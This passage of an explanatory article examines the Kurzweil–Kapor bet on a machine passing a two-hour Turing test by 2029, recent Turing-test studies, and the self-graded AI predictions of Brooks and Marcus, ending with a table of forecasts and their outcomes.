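- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

This test is demanding even for a machine that nobody could tell from a person. Suppose the judges know that one of the four candidates is a machine but can only guess which. Each judge then calls the machine human three times out of four, so it fools at least two of them about 84 per cent of the time. Even though ties count in its favour, it finishes in the top two of the ranking only about half the time, so it might fail a single trial. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the machine must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

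Machines have passed much easier tests. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a teenage boy, fooled 33 per cent of the judges in five-minute conversations, The Daily Dot reported. The organisers had set the threshold at 30 per cent and announced a pass. But Kurzweil thought the chatbot fell short and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

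In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a better experiment. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the judges chose it 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Headlines such as *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) are therefore accurate if the test is short.

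The bet gives judges at least 24 times as long with each candidate as Jones and Bergen did. Their judges were students and paid online volunteers, while Kapor can help to choose people who are good at catching machines. He wrote in 2002 that a computer without human experiences couldn't fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Two hours would give such a judge time, for example, to return to an earlier story and check whether the details still fit.

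The bet remains open. Together, 524 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning on the bet's Metaculus page, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil describes a film he was making in which an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor was implying that Kurzweil was off by centuries. Kapor had actually written that nobody could foresee when, or even if, a machine would pass, and that he doubted it would happen within their lifetimes. A pass in 2033 would still count heavily against that broader view. But if Kurzweil's prediction can be four years out and still count as essentially correct, he needs to say how large an error would prove him wrong.

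### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report. In March 2026 the Russian state news agency РИА Новости repeated his claim of 86 per cent accuracy in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества*. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, an Argentine newspaper article, reports that he thinks 2029 might prove conservative.

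Kurzweil has kept the same dates for so long that his predictions are easier to check than those of forecasters who revise theirs every year. His prediction for 2029 is less clear. The bet requires only a convincing conversation, but the Russian report describes AGI as a computer that can do any job a person can, better and faster. A machine could win him the bet and still fall far short of that description.

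### Grading the sceptics

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly reviews of them. Brooks grades himself, as Kurzweil does, but *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and on surprises he had failed to predict eight years earlier.

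Some of his predictions are as vague as Kurzweil's. He expected people to agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning, so the prediction, taken literally, has not yet come true. A reader who doesn't accept smartphones as Kurzweil's vanished computers should be equally strict here.

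In many of his other predictions, Brooks gives a year before which he doesn't expect something to happen. For a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, that year is 2048. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) reports that he still considers this far harder than most people imagine. Such predictions help people know what not to wait for, but their accuracy needs to be judged against a careful baseline. If something has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, a person who knows nothing about it can predict that it won't happen in the next five years and be right 77 per cent of the time.

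The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, also graded his own predictions, so his score calls for the same caution. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, a better score than Kurzweil's. His first prediction in the new list is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He admits that few people would publicly disagree, so he won't earn much credit if he's right.

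In 2026 Brooks decided to drop the tables of his 2018 predictions from his yearly reviews. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the remaining dates are getting sparse and that many things have gone in directions nobody expected. He will still review the same three fields, along with five new predictions that run to January 2036. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* lists the new predictions, including one that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. He calls them "directional", and they may be harder to grade than a table of dates. Outsiders can still check the old predictions, but they are less likely to do so without the tables.

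Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011 that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near. Nobody can confirm this before 2100, and it isn't clear what would count as confirmation, since people might go on wondering long after a machine had matched them at every intellectual task. Their claim that human-level AI was unlikely by 2045 is more definite and so fairer to grade, but that date is almost twenty years away. They gave no date for their expectation that AI research wouldn't speed up much, but it has already fared badly.

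### Being right for the wrong reason

The bet's two essays let readers check the reasons as well as the date. Kurzweil expected engineers to succeed by working out how the brain operates, perhaps with blood-cell-sized scanners that would travel through its capillaries by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts quotes similar reasoning from his 2005 book, where he wrote that databases of brain scans and models were doubling in size about once a year. He thought that once a machine had basic language skills, it could read all of human literature and learn the rest.

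Kapor thought a machine could not learn enough from reading to pass as human. He argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know about their bodies and feelings. He thought a machine that had only read books would be an "idiot savant" that a judge could easily spot.

Kurzweil and Kapor were both partly wrong. Nobody has sent scanners through the brain's capillaries, as Kurzweil expected they would, and language models didn't need the basic language skills he thought they would need before they could start reading, because they acquired those skills from the text itself. Text also contained far more everyday knowledge than Kapor expected. If a machine passes the test by 2029, Kurzweil will still have been right about the date and the value of reading.

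Kurzweil also claimed that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed Turing test without fully human intelligence. If a machine passes the test that decides the bet but still fails at ordinary office work, this claim will be false, and the date it passed won't be when AI reached human level.

Kapor could also win the bet just because nobody had prepared a machine to pass as human for two hours, which would show nothing about the limits of computers. Companies generally train their chatbots to admit to being machines, and Jones and Bergen had to give theirs a human character to play.

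### Predictions that have not come due

Most of the famous predictions in the debate still have years to run.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1965 | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil: a computer beats the world chess champion | 1990 | 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Kurzweil: a brain's worth of computing for about $6,000 | 1999 | 2019 | Did not happen |
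| Myers: no computer can work out everything a protein does from its sequence | 2010 | 2020 | Correct |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Not due |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2030 | Not due |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Not due |
| Allen and Greaves: human-level AI still unlikely to have arrived | 2011 | 2045 | Not due |
| Brooks: no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | 2018 | 2048 | Not due |

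Whether a prediction says that an event will or won't happen by a certain year, it can be settled early only if the event happens. That would prove the enthusiasts right and the sceptics wrong, so a tally of predictions settled before their deadlines would always favour the enthusiasts. If a machine wins Kurzweil's bet for him in 2027, for example, he is proved right at once, but Allen and Greaves can't be proved right before 2045.
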